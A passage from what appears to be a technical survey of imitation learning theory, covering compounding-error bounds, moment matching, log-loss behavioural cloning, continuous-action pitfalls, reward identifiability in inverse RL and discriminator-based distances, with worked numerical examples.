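This reproduces the true gap in all three columns of the table. The gap is 100 × 100 × 0.0005 = 5 for the permanent fall, 1 × 100 × 0.0005 = 0.05 for the harmless slip, and 1 × 100 × 0.05 = 5 for the imitator that stays down. A small H therefore helps only if the imitator also has a low error rate in the states it visits, which we can't measure from demonstrations.

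*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) used the lemma to classify imitation methods. A *moment* is the expected value of some function of states and actions, so Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations are moments. Like Syed and Schapire, Swamy and colleagues treat training as a game against an opponent. Their opponent chooses the function on which the imitator and the expert differ most.

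The opponent can choose from three families of functions. *Reward moments* are functions that could be the reward for a single step, and their averages are compared over complete runs of the two policies. Ho and Ermon's adversarial imitation solves this problem or a closely related one. *Off-policy action-value moments* come from the expert-state form, with the unknown Qᴵ replaced by the least favourable function that could be an action value. This family, which includes behavioural cloning, needs only a fixed set of demonstrations. *On-policy action-value moments* come from the imitator-state form, with Qᴱ replaced in the same way. They require runs of the imitator and an interactive expert.

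In the table below, ε is the largest difference that remains after training, averaged over steps and measured relative to the size of the functions in the family. The bounds leave out constant factors.

| What the learner matches | Runs the imitator | Queries the expert | Upper bound on the gap | Worst gap constructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward moments | Yes | No | εT | εT |
| Off-policy action values | No | No | εT² | εT² |
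| On-policy action values | Yes | Yes | εHT | εT |

Swamy and colleagues obtain all three worst cases from an environment like the ledge with a permanent fall. For reward moments, the imitator steps off with probability ε. The opponent can penalise both the wrong step and all the time spent at the bottom, so the average difference is ε per step and the gap is εT. For off-policy action values, the imitator can step off with the higher probability εT, because the comparison covers only the expert's states. The mistake appears there on one step out of T, so the average difference is still ε. The fall still loses about T points, so the gap is εT × T.

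As with the occupancy and cloning bounds, the two values of ε are not directly comparable. On the ledge, ε is 0.05 for reward moments and 0.0005 for off-policy action values, and both bounds equal 5.

Reward matching can also be much harder to compute. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a tree in which every action leads to a new state. With two actions at each of 100 steps, a learner matching rewards has to search among 2¹⁰⁰ possible paths, while one matching action values can treat each step separately and consider only 200 options.

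For on-policy action values, the constructed gap of εT is smaller than the upper bound εHT unless H is about 1, in which case these methods have the same guarantee as reward matching. When H is close to T, their bound is no better than the one for cloning. A sufficient condition for a given H is that, after any single action, the expert needs at most H − 1 further steps to return to the states it would have occupied anyway.

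A further result of Swamy and colleagues shows how serious an irreversible mistake can be even with an interactive expert. In their example the expert stays in a good state forever. A wrong action leads permanently to a bad state, where every step loses 1 point. The imitator takes the wrong action with a small probability κ on every step, so the expected loss is

Σₜ κ(1 − κ)ᵗ⁻¹ (T − t),

which is about κT²/2 as long as κT is well below 1. With κ = 0.0005 it is about 2.4 points for T = 100 and 9.6 for T = 200. Doubling the length of the episode quadruples the loss. (The growth can't continue indefinitely, since an imitator that falls early in nearly every episode loses about T.) To keep the loss proportional to T, the error rate must shrink in proportion to 1/T. An interactive expert can reveal the error but doesn't make it any cheaper.

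Weighting mistakes by value can also make imitation easier. Swamy and colleagues simulated a drone flying through a forest, with an expert that passed some trees on the left and others on the right. A learner that matched the average action flew straight into a tree. Corrections from an interactive expert did not help, because the learner averaged those too. A learner that compared only whether the drone swerved away from the tree, in either direction, got through.

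### Cloning with log loss over long episodes

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the T² bound makes behavioural cloning seem unsuitable for long tasks partly because of how the earlier analysis measured error. They study cloning trained with *log loss*, which means maximising the probability of the recorded actions. Developers usually train language models to predict text in the same way.

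The older argument averages the error over steps and then multiplies by T to account for what happens after a mistake. Foster and colleagues instead use ρ, the probability that the two policies disagree at least once in an episode. An episode without any disagreement earns the same reward under either policy. If total reward always lies between 0 and R, an episode with a disagreement can lose at most R, so

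J(expert) − J(imitator) ≤ R × ρ.

On the ledge, ρ is 0.05 and R is 100, so the bound is again 5. The advantage is that a given ρ is easier to detect with log loss. The imitator assigns each flawless demonstration a probability of 0.95, so it assigns 100 of them a joint probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, while the expert's own policy assigns them 100 per cent. If the learner can choose the expert's policy, maximising probability will strongly favour it. This calculation doesn't involve T, because log loss is summed over the episode and a single unreliable step counts in full.

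The formal proof measures the distance between the two policies' distributions over complete episodes with the squared Hellinger distance, Σ(√P − √Q)². For a deterministic expert, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state, the gap is at most 4R times this distance. On the ledge that gives about 20, compared with the true 5. Combining this with a standard result on maximum likelihood, Foster and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − δ,

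J(expert) − J(imitator) ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies that the learner can choose from.

If a developer has 1,000 candidate policies, an episode can earn up to 100 points, and the developer wants 95 per cent confidence that the gap is at most 1 point, the developer needs about 8,500 demonstrations under the formula. The number is the same for episodes of 100 or 10,000 steps if the total reward can't exceed 1 and the acceptable gap stays at 1 per cent of that maximum. If each step can add up to 1 point and the acceptable gap stays at 1 point, doubling T doubles the number of demonstrations needed instead of quadrupling it.

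These guarantees hold only if the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, an assumption known as *realisability*, and the number of candidate policies does not grow quickly with T. The second condition usually means using one set of parameters for all steps. If the learner instead chose separately among 1,000 rules at each of the 100 steps, log |Π| would be 100 times larger and the formula would require about 556,000 demonstrations. With rewards on every step, this restores the dependence on T².

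If the expert is stochastic rather than deterministic, the leading term in the bound becomes proportional to √(σ²/n), where σ² is the variance in return that comes from the expert's own choices. (This σ is not the one in the chi-squared bound.) Halving the gap then takes four times as many demonstrations, and with rewards on every step the number needed can again grow with T². Foster and colleagues show that this number grows only linearly in T if no single action raises or lowers the expected return by more than a constant.

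They also prove that interactive experts bring no general improvement under these conditions. In some tasks, every mistake loses at most 1 point, yet no method can guarantee an expected gap smaller than a constant times T/n, even if it can query the expert. An interactive expert can still help with some kinds of policies, including those with separate parameters for each step.

Their experiments agree with the theory where the conditions hold. They trained imitators to control a simulated two-legged walker and to play the Atari game BeamRider, with rewards scaled so that the expert's total didn't change with T. The gap did not grow with T, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly. In a third task, closing sequences of brackets in the correct order, the gap grew with T, and longer sequences seemed to require a more complex policy, judging by the norms of the expert network's weights. In every experiment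 the imitator had the same network architecture as the expert, which ensured realisability but isn't possible for a developer copying a human driver.

When the learner can't represent the expert, the result depends on how the mismatch is measured. If even the best available policy disagrees with the expert on a small share of steps, the resulting loss can still be proportional to R × T. If that policy is close to the expert in chi-squared divergence over whole episodes, Foster and colleagues obtain a bound without the extra factor of T. For models that generate text, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) proves that a learner with unlimited computing power can avoid this amplification of errors, but that efficient algorithms can reduce it only up to a point.

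Viano and colleagues tested imitators with narrower networks than the expert's. As the networks narrowed, their method, which queries the expert and learns action values, kept more of the expert's return than behavioural cloning did. In theory, the method needs to represent only the expert's action values, which can be much simpler than the expert's policy. They also prove that representing only the action values is not enough in general when the imitator learns from demonstrations alone.

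### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Realisability and a low ρ are plausible when actions are discrete, such as words or moves in a game. A robot arm's actions are real numbers, and an imitator almost never reproduces them exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example. A learner observes n values of an unknown function whose slope never exceeds 1. It can estimate the function to within about 1/n, but its estimate at a new point has zero probability of being exactly right. In Foster and colleagues' terms, ρ is then 1 and the bound is R, which is uninformative.

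The obvious remedy is to measure the size of the action errors instead of their frequency. If Qᴵ changes by at most L when the action changes by one unit, the expert-state form of the lemma gives

gap ≤ L × (the summed size of the action errors on the expert's states).

This bound is good when L is small, but L depends on what the imitator does after a small displacement, in states where it may have no training data.

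Simchowitz and colleagues prove that L can grow exponentially with T even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is *exponentially stable*, both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control. Exponential stability means that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast. For any learner restricted to smooth policies that have no memory and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state, there is a system in which the loss is at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ × ε, up to a fixed cap. Here ε is the action error that a good supervised learner could achieve on the expert's states.

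The proof uses two systems that produce identical demonstrations. The state has two coordinates, and near the point where the expert comes to rest, the first coordinate is zero in every demonstration. With one choice of the parameters, the expert in system A would respond to a displacement x in that coordinate with an action of −1.2x, and the expert in system B with 0.95x. Neither response appears in the demonstrations, so the imitator must choose a response ax without knowing which system it is in. Each step then multiplies the displacement by 1.2 + a in system A and by a − 0.95 in system B.

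No value of a keeps both multipliers between −1 and 1. The best compromise, a = −0.125, gives 1.075 in one system and −1.075 in the other, so an initial error of 0.0005 grows to about 0.69 after 100 steps. Doing nothing would have been safe, because the second coordinate would have damped the first in system A. But copying the expert's response to the second coordinate, which the demonstrations show, cancels that damping.

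This limit applies to every method that learns only from the demonstrations, including adversarial imitation when it makes no further runs in the environment. It holds even if the learner knows the true reward, because the learner still doesn't know how the system responds. For systems that are unstable without the expert's control, Simchowitz and colleagues prove the stronger result that the loss can grow as 2ᵀ, up to a cap, whatever kind of policy the learner uses. Their construction needs a high-dimensional state, with at least 43 dimensions for T = 100.

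These are worst cases, and the simulated walker that Foster and colleagues used showed no such growth, though it also has continuous actions. But the theorem shows that a low error on held-out demonstrations can't rule out this growth. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained a standard cloning policy on their difficult system, its error on held-out data fell during training while its performance when run by itself got worse. Random actions did better than any of the learned policies, because the system settles by itself.

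For stable systems, there are several ways around the limit. A policy with memory can infer which system it is in from how the system reacts to its first action. A policy whose randomness depends on the state can try both responses with equal probability. In a one-dimensional version of the problem, one of the two responses cancels the error completely, so the chance that any error remains halves with every step, although in rare cases the error grows very large first. A policy that changes abruptly between nearby states can also work.

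These results may help explain why two popular robotics techniques work. Diffusion policies gradually refine random noise into actions, so their randomness can vary with the state. *Action chunking* means predicting several actions at once and carrying them out without checking the state in between. In the experiments on the difficult system, a diffusion policy did better than standard cloning, and adding chunking removed the exponential growth. The system's own stability had time to reduce the error during each chunk. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking as a remedy, along with demonstrations that include deliberate exploration.

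Action chunking depends on errors shrinking while the policy acts without new observations, and recent measurements cast doubt on that. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) introduces action errors in individual states and tracks how they spread, both within a chunk and when the policy plans again. Errors clearly shrank in few states. Where it was clear whether errors grew or shrank, growth was common and varied strongly with the state and the number of steps.

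Another approach is to divide continuous actions into a finite set, which makes log loss usable again. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) derives a bound that grows with T² and includes the error from rounding the actions. The bound requires a form of stability and a policy that stays smooth after rounding. Fixed bins meet the smoothness condition more reliably than learned ones, especially with a deterministic expert.

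Better data can also solve the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain cloning with a smooth policy is enough if the expert's states are spread out enough, for instance because random noise disturbs the expert during the demonstrations. If the expert stabilises the system, the loss grows only linearly with T once the action error is small enough, even if the system would be unstable without control. In the two-system example, a few demonstrations with a nonzero first coordinate would show whether the expert responds with −1.2x or 0.95x.

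## Working out which action values the demonstrations leave open

Demonstrations show which actions an expert takes, but not how much reward the other actions would lose. The same demonstrations can therefore fit different environments, and the same imitator's true-reward gap can vary widely between them. More demonstrations help with states that the expert rarely visits, but not with actions that the expert never takes. Several theorems limit how fast the gap can shrink as the number of demonstrations grows.

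### Two worlds with identical demonstrations

An episode has T = 100 steps, and every step earns 1 unless the policy takes action b. Action b leads to the same next state as the expert's action would. It earns 0 in a mild world and −999 in a harsh one. The expert never takes b, so its total reward is 100 in both worlds.

The imitator behaves like the expert except that it takes b on one step in 1,000, or 0.1 times per episode on average. Its expected loss is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 points in the mild world and 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 points, the expert's entire return, in the harsh one. The total variation distance between the two occupancy measures is 0.001 in both worlds.

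Any set of demonstrations is also equally likely in both worlds, because its probability depends only on the starting states, the expert's policy and the results of the expert's actions, which are all the same. A method that uses only the demonstrations and the occupancy distance must therefore give the same answer in both worlds. If it guarantees an upper bound on the gap, that bound must be at least 100, even in the mild world. If it gives a single estimate, the one with the smallest worst-case error is 50.05, which is off by 49.95 in either world. Unlimited demonstrations would not change this, and neither would running the imitator without observing rewards, because b leads to the same states in both worlds.

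By the performance difference lemma, the whole gap comes from the difference in value between the expert's action and b. That difference is 1 in the mild world and 1,000 in the harsh one. This example is simpler than most real cases because we know where b leads. For an action like stepping off the ledge, the demonstrations show neither the reward nor the states that follow.

### Actions that the expert takes rarely

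If the expert does take b, but only once in 10,000 steps, the demonstrations may not contain it. If the steps are independent, fifty demonstrations of 100 steps miss it with probability 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.61. A 95 per cent chance of seeing it requires about 300 demonstrations. Ordinary demonstrations also don't record rewards, so even when b appears, it looks the same whether it earns 0 or −999.

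A sample this small also gives a poor estimate of how often the expert takes b. One occurrence in 5,000 steps gives an estimated rate of 0.0002, twice the true rate. In the harsh world, an imitator that copied this estimate would lose 20 points per episode to b, compared with the expert's 10. If b never occurs in the 5,000 steps, the expert's rate could still be as high as 0.0006 at 95 per cent confidence. The expert might then be losing 60 points per episode, so the gap for the imitator that takes b once in 1,000 steps could be from 40 to 100 points.

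### Assuming that the expert is optimal

Much of inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert earns as much true reward as any policy could. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, study the set of all reward functions for which this is true of a given deterministic expert. In every state that the expert reaches, a reward function in this set must satisfy

Q(s, expert's action) ≥ Q(s,a) for every other action a.

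In the two-worlds example, b doesn't affect the next state, so the condition only requires that b earn at most 1. Rewards of 0, −999 and −1,000,000 all satisfy it. The assumption rules out b being better than the expert's action but doesn't limit how much worse it can be.

More generally, Lazzati and colleagues point out that a deterministic expert is always optimal under a reward of 0 for its actions and −1 for all others. Replacing −1 with −1,000 keeps the expert optimal and makes every imitator's gap 1,000 times larger.

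The assumption that the expert is optimal provides even less information about states the expert never reaches. It implies that no route through those states can earn more in total than following the expert, but it doesn't rank the actions available there. For example, an imitator at the bottom of the ledge can't infer from the expert's optimality whether to climb or wait.

Comparing action values also requires knowing where each action leads. Lazzati and colleagues allow for a second dataset, collected by a policy that explores more than the expert. If that policy never tries some state-action pairs, even infinite data can't determine the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations. They therefore estimate a smaller set containing only rewards that certainly fit, and a larger set that leaves out only those that certainly don't. Any reward in the larger set but not the smaller remains undecided.

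An expert that sometimes errs can reveal more about action values than a perfect one. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) analyse experts whose objective includes a bonus for randomness. Such an expert takes every action with some probability, which falls exponentially as the action's value falls. If the scale of the randomness is 1 point, an action that is 5 points worse than another is e⁻⁵ times as likely, or about 0.7 per cent as likely. Action frequencies then measure how much worse an action is, provided the model is right and its scale is known.

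But this works poorly for the worst actions, because the expert almost never takes them. If b never appears in 5,000 steps, its probability is likely below 0.0006, which makes it at least 7.4 points worse than the expert's usual action. It could just as well be 1,000 points worse. Even knowing this expert's policy exactly doesn't determine the reward function. Cao and colleagues prove that one can recover the reward, up to a constant, from demonstrations under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

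Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) distinguishes applications in which all the fitting rewards lead to the same result from those in which they don't, such as reusing an inferred reward in a new environment. Judging an imitator that takes b is also a harmful case. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) reviews work that narrows the set of fitting rewards by combining several kinds of feedback about the same reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) instead uses several imperfect demonstrators and proves that the set shrinks as their number grows.

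### How the gap shrinks with more demonstrations

A learner that always avoids b has no gap in either world, so one might try to train an imitator that does only what the expert does. But some of the expert's own states may be missing from the data. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, calculated how much reward the imitator can lose as a result. They considered problems with S states and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, where the dynamics and the expert's rule can change from step to step.

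With a deterministic expert, behavioural cloning can copy the right action in any state that appears in the data at the current step, so it can go wrong only in states that don't. A state that the expert occupies with probability p at a given step is missing from all n demonstrations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected probability of meeting an unseen state. This contribution is largest at p ≈ 1/n, because more common states are usually in the data and the expert seldom reaches rarer ones. No state can add more than 1/(en), where e ≈ 2.718.

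The S states together add at most S/(en) at each step. A mistake at step t can lose the reward for that step and all later ones, or T − t + 1 points. Summing over the episode gives

expected gap ≤ S × T × (T + 1) / (2en),

which is proportional to ST²/n. With 12 states, 100 steps and 1,000 demonstrations, this is about 22 points out of 100.

Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that no other method can improve on ST²/n by more than a constant factor in the worst case. In their example, one bad state earns nothing and can never be left. In every other state, the expert's action earns 1 and draws the next state at random from a fixed distribution, while any other action earns 0 and leads to the bad state. The distribution gives each of S − 2 rare states probability 1/(n + 1) and one common state the rest. The expert's action is an independent random choice for each state and step, so seeing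 it at one state and step gives no information about the expert's action at any other.

With S = 12 and n = 1,000, there are ten rare states. At each step, the learner has about a 0.0037 chance of landing in a rare state that is missing from the data at that step. If there are two actions, any learner guesses wrong half the time in such a state, so it falls into the bad state with probability 0.0018 per step. Its expected loss is 8.7 points for T = 100 and 32.8 points for T = 200, almost four times as much.

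An interactive expert doesn't help here, because a learner that departs from the expert's action goes to the bad state and learns nothing more in that episode. It learns the most by following the expert throughout, which produces an ordinary demonstration. This makes the result stronger than Ross and Bagnell's earlier example of compounding error, where a single demonstration removes the gap. For stochastic experts, copying the recorded action frequencies gives nearly the same guarantee, with an extra factor of log n.

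The T² arises because the expert can follow a different rule at each step. The guarantees of Foster and colleagues also grow with T² in that case. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, 2026) restates the limit for discounted problems in which the expert follows a single rule. A gap of ε then requires about S/((1 − γ)²ε) examples, where each example is one state-action pair rather than a whole episode. For 12 states, γ = 0.99 and a gap of 1 point, that is 120,000 pairs, the number in 1,200 episodes of 100 steps.

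### What knowing the dynamics adds

A learner that knows where every action leads, for instance from an accurate simulator, could solve the bad-state example without seeing the rare states, by avoiding the actions that lead to the bad state. It can also plan a way back after a mistake.

The 2020 paper introduces MIMIC-MD, which splits the demonstrations in half and copies the expert's action in every state that appears in the first half. In the remaining, unseen states, it chooses actions so that episodes that have reached an unseen state visit later states about as often as such episodes do in the second half. By step t, an episode has reached an unseen state with probability at most about St/n, so the method has to estimate only this small part of the occupancy measure. The estimation error at step t is then about S√t/n, which sums to about ST^1.5/n over all steps.

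Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, showed that the factor T^1.5 is unavoidable with three or more states. In their simplest example, the agent waits in a safe state and has about a 1/n chance of reaching a junction at each step. One action at the junction leads permanently to a state earning 1 per step, and the other to a state earning 0. The expert may choose differently at each step. More than a third of the steps have no recorded visit to the junction, so the learner has to guess the expert's choice at those steps. Some guesses send the imitator to the rewarding state too often and others too rarely. These errors partly cancel, so the uncertainty at step t grows with √t instead of t.

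The table summarises the results for a deterministic expert, leaving out constants and logarithms. The limit of T^1.5/n also requires n to be at least 6T.

| What the learner has | Best guarantee | Limit for every method |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | ST²/n | ST²/n |
| An interactive expert for n episodes | ST²/n | ST²/n |
| Demonstrations and known dynamics | The smaller of ST^1.5/n and T√(S/n) | The larger of T^1.5/n and ST/n |

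The assumption that the expert is optimal can reduce these gaps, but only if the learner knows the dynamics. In the junction example, an optimal expert would always choose the rewarding state, so one recorded visit would show the learner what to do at every step. Rajaraman and colleagues give a method whose gap on this example is roughly proportional to T/n. If the learner doesn't know the dynamics, the assumption doesn't improve the worst case, because the expert in the bad-state example already earns the maximum reward at every step.

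### Copying the accidents of a small sample

As Ho and Ermon warned, exactly matching the recorded data would bar the imitator from every state-action pair that the data lack. This would help in the two-worlds example, because it would rule out b. In other cases an exact match is impossible. For example, if every recorded episode of the toy car starts at the centre, an exact match would require the imitator never to be at the edge, but a tenth of all episodes start there.

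In this case, the imitator that most closely matches the recorded data still steers at the edge, which is the right action, even though no demonstration shows it. Its total variation distance from the data is 0.01, compared with 0.10 for an imitator that holds straight and ends up in the ditch. Behavioural cloning gives no reason to prefer steering, because its loss does not depend on where an action leads.

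But matching can also make the imitator abandon an action that the data show clearly. Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation*, using a problem with two states, one good and one poor. The first step earns nothing. From the second step on, the agent stays where it is, and each step in the good state earns 1. An episode starts in the poor state with probability 1/√n. From there, the expert's action leads to either state with equal probability, while the alternative always keeps the agent in the poor state. From the good state, every action leads to either state with equal probability.

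With n = 100 and T = 100, about ten demonstrations start in the poor state, and all of them show the expert's action. Cloning copies that action and has no gap. However, although the true rate of ending up in the poor state is one half, there is an 18 per cent probability that 55 or more of the 100 demonstrations do so by chance. If exactly 55 do, an imitator that matches occupancy can fit the data better by taking the alternative action whenever it starts in the poor state, because it then also ends up there 55 per cent of the time. Its expected return is 44.55, compared with the expert's 49.5.

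If exactly ten demonstrations start in the poor state, this imitator's average total variation distance from the data is 0.001 per step. The expert's is 0.0495, so a developer who ranked policies by distance from the data would prefer the imitator to the expert. A smaller excess has a weaker effect; with 53 demonstrations in the poor state, the best match takes the wrong action 60 per cent of the time.

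Swamy and colleagues show that the gap from matching the data can be proportional to T/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many for cloning. With S = 12, T = 100 and n = 100,000, the formulas give gaps of 1.2 for cloning, 1.1 for matching the data and 0.12 for MIMIC-MD, ignoring constants. Training both a cloned and a matched imitator and keeping the better one doesn't solve the problem, because some tasks combine the difficulties of both.

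*Replay estimation* extends the idea behind MIMIC-MD to larger problems. The learner clones the expert and runs the clone many times in a simulator. It keeps the parts of each run where the clone is likely to be right and uses the original demonstrations for the rest. To decide how far to trust a run, it gives each state a weight between 0 and 1 for how well the demonstrations cover it, then multiplies the weights along the run. In the two-state problem, 10,000 simulated runs would put the estimated share in the poor state within about one percentage point of one half, so the imitator would gain almost nothing by taking the wrong action.

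In simulated robot tasks with about 1,000 steps per episode, the researchers estimated coverage by training several clones and measuring how much their actions differed. With 12 demonstrations, replay estimation performed almost as well as the expert on a walking task, while plain matching made little progress. Replay estimation also did better when random noise disturbed the robot. After publication, the researchers improved the baseline and fixed errors in their own code, which narrowed the difference on the noisy tasks but did not remove it.

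Replay estimation improves the estimate of the expert's occupancy measure but gives no information about the value of b, because it replays only actions that the clone predicts the expert would take.

### Listing the values that are missing

A developer can still work out which missing values matter for a particular imitator. The first step is to run the imitator and list the states it reaches and the actions it takes there. The next is to mark the pairs that the demonstrations cover. If the expert is deterministic and the imitator takes the expert's recorded action, that pair adds nothing to the gap. For every other pair, the developer estimates the worst plausible loss, meaning the most reward that this one action could lose if the expert took over afterwards. Then

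gap ≤ the sum, over uncovered pairs, of (uses per episode) × (worst plausible loss).

Here is how this might look for a warehouse robot with 100 steps per episode.

| What the imitator does | Steps per episode | Worst plausible loss per step | Contribution to the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the expert's action in a covered state | 98.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes a longer route from a covered state | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
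| Drives along an aisle missing from the demonstrations | 0.09 | 5 | 0.45 |
| Reverses close to people | 0.01 | 500 | 5.00 |

The bound is 5.65 points, and nearly nine tenths of it comes from an action the robot takes once in 10,000 steps. Learning more about that action would reduce the bound far more than further demonstrations of ordinary driving would.

Developers have to estimate the worst plausible losses from sources other than the demonstrations, such as repair costs, accident records or physical limits. Even partial knowledge can lower the estimate a great deal. If a developer knows only that rewards in the two-worlds example lie between −999 and 1, a single use of b on the first step could lose 100,000 points, because it might lead to a permanent state earning −999 per step. Knowing that b doesn't change the next state reduces the maximum loss to 1,000. Also assuming that the expert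 is optimal would not reduce it further.

If the expert is stochastic, an action that appears in the data can still add to the gap when the imitator takes it more often than the expert does. In the earlier example, the imitator lost 90 points per episode by taking a rare action at ten times the expert's rate.

With continuous states, hardly any state occurs twice, so the developer has to decide how similar a recorded state must be to a given state to count as covering it. Disagreement among several clones is a convenient way to find gaps in coverage, but clones trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. The list can also miss actions that the imitator takes very rarely. If b doesn't occur in 1,000 test episodes of 100 steps, the imitator could still take it on up to about 0.003 per cent of steps, at 95 per cent confidence. If the worst plausible loss is 1,000 points each time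 b occurs, this adds 3 points per episode to the bound.

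## Checking a distance measured by a trained discriminator

Most tasks have too many state-action pairs to compute the distance between two occupancy measures exactly. Developers usually train a discriminator on samples from both policies instead, and measure how well it separates them. This gives only the largest difference that the network can represent and that training finds. If the true reward depends on some other difference, the measured distance can be zero while the true-reward gap is large.

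### The neural network distance

Let F be the set of functions that the discriminator can represent, where each function f gives every state-action pair a score. Xu and colleagues define the distance between expert and imitator as

dist(F) = the maximum, over all f in F, of Σₛ,ₐ [dᴱ(s,a) − dᴵ(s,a)] f(s,a).

This distance is the largest difference in average score that any function in F produces. Researchers call it an *integral probability metric*, or the *neural network distance* when F is a set of neural networks.

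The meaning of the distance depends on F. It is the total variation if F contains every function with values between 0 and 1, and the true-reward gap per step if F contains only the true reward. Xu and colleagues point out the extreme case in which F contains only constant functions. A constant has the same average under any two policies, so the distance is zero for every imitator, however low its true reward.

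A discriminator with unlimited capacity can make the opposite error and overstate the distance. When states are continuous, a large enough network can memorise the samples and score every recorded expert pair 1 and every imitator pair 0. The measured distance is then 1 even if the imitator copies the expert perfectly.

### Matching features, different reward

Suppose a delivery robot can drive fast or slowly, and is near people on 10 per cent of its steps whatever it does. It earns 1 point per step but loses 10 points for each fast step near people. The expert drives slowly when people are near and fast otherwise. The imitator drives fast on a random 90 per cent of its steps.

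| Share of steps | Expert | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Near people, fast | 0 | 0.09 |
| Near people, slow | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Nobody near, fast | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Nobody near, slow | 0 | 0.09 |

A developer who compares the two robots finds that each is near people 10 per cent of the time and drives fast 90 per cent of the time. Over 100 steps, however, the expert earns 100 points and the imitator earns 100 − 10 × 9 = 10.

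No weighted sum of these two features, plus a constant, can reproduce the true reward. To match it, c₀ + c₁ × near + c₂ × fast must equal 1 when the robot is slow and alone, so c₀ is 1. It must also equal 1 when the robot is only near people or only fast, so c₁ and c₂ are both zero. But then a fast step near people would also earn 1, when its true reward is −9. The true reward is therefore outside the *linear span* of the features, which is the set of all such sums.

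Adding a third feature that equals 1 when the robot is both fast and near people would reveal the difference, since its average is 0 for the expert and 0.09 for the imitator. More demonstrations would not help, because the two existing features already match exactly.

### Bounding the gap when the reward is in the span

If the true reward is in the linear span of F, we can write it as r = c₀ + Σᵢ cᵢfᵢ, where every fᵢ belongs to F. The constant cancels when we subtract one return from the other. Provided that F also contains the negative of each of its functions, the average of each fᵢ differs between the policies by at most dist(F), so

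J(expert) − J(imitator) ≤ T × C × dist(F),

where C is the smallest possible sum of the absolute weights |cᵢ|. Xu and colleagues call C the *compatible coefficient*. It measures how hard the true reward is to build from the discriminators. With the third feature included, the robot's reward is 1 − 10 × (near and fast), so C is 10. The bound is 100 × 10 × 0.09 = 90, which is the true gap.

In practice the distance is an estimate from samples. The full theorem states that, with high probability,

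J(expert) − J(imitator) ≤ T × C × (approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error).

The approximation error is the smallest measured distance that any available policy could achieve. The optimisation error is how far training stopped short of that minimum. The estimation error comes from using a finite sample of m pairs from each policy, and it grows as F becomes richer.

A richer F therefore tends to reduce C, because it offers more functions from which to build the reward, but it also gives the discriminator more ways to fit chance patterns in a small sample. Making F too simple can do as much harm. Suppose the discriminators give fast driving near people a score of only 0.01 instead of 1. The true distance shrinks to 0.0009 and C rises to 1,000. The bound is still 90 if the distance is measured perfectly, but a measurement error of 0.001 now changes the bound by 100 points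 instead of 1.

The theorem is more useful for understanding this trade-off than for certifying a particular imitator. Part of the estimation error doesn't depend on how rich F is. For scores between −1 and 1, that part equals 12√(log(2/δ)/m), where δ is the chance that the bound fails. At 95 per cent confidence, it is 0.42 for m = 3,000 pairs and 0.023 for a million, which would add 420 and 23 points respectively to the robot's bound. The proof also assumes that the pairs are independent, but successive steps of an episode are usually similar.

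### The 2020 locomotion experiments

Xu and colleagues compared imitation methods on three simulated robots: the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and the one-legged Hopper. They gave each method in the table below three expert demonstrations of 1,000 steps and trained it three times. The figures are average discounted returns at γ = 0.999.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
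| Expert | 4,097 | 2,223 | 3,152 |
| Behavioural cloning | 537 | 408 | 995 |
| Adversarial imitation | 3,339 | 2,178 | 2,912 |
| Feature matching (Abbeel and Ng) | −1,150 | 1,878 | 1,040 |
| Game against the worst feature weights (Syed and Schapire) | −1,509 | 1,732 | 1,766 |

Adversarial imitation came closest to the expert on all three robots, while the two methods that use predefined features did very badly on HalfCheetah. Features that left out part of the reward could explain this, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause. As in the 2019 experiments, the advantage over cloning depended on long episodes, and at γ = 0.9 cloning had the higher average return on every robot.

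A second experiment varied how rich the discriminator was by adding a *gradient penalty*, which favours functions whose scores change gradually. Moderate penalties of 0.1 or 1 gave better results than no penalty or a penalty of 10. This agrees with the predicted trade-off, although a smoother discriminator may also make the policy easier to train. Using fewer network layers should also reduce the estimation error, but the researchers saw no significant effect on performance.

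### A guarantee for every reward in a chosen class

A developer can instead choose a class of possible rewards in advance and use it as F. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a bound for a learner that knows the environment's dynamics and selects the policy closest to the demonstrations by this distance. If the true reward is in the class, the true-reward gap is at most 2Δ, where Δ is the largest error, over all rewards in the class, in estimating the expert's expected return from the demonstrations.

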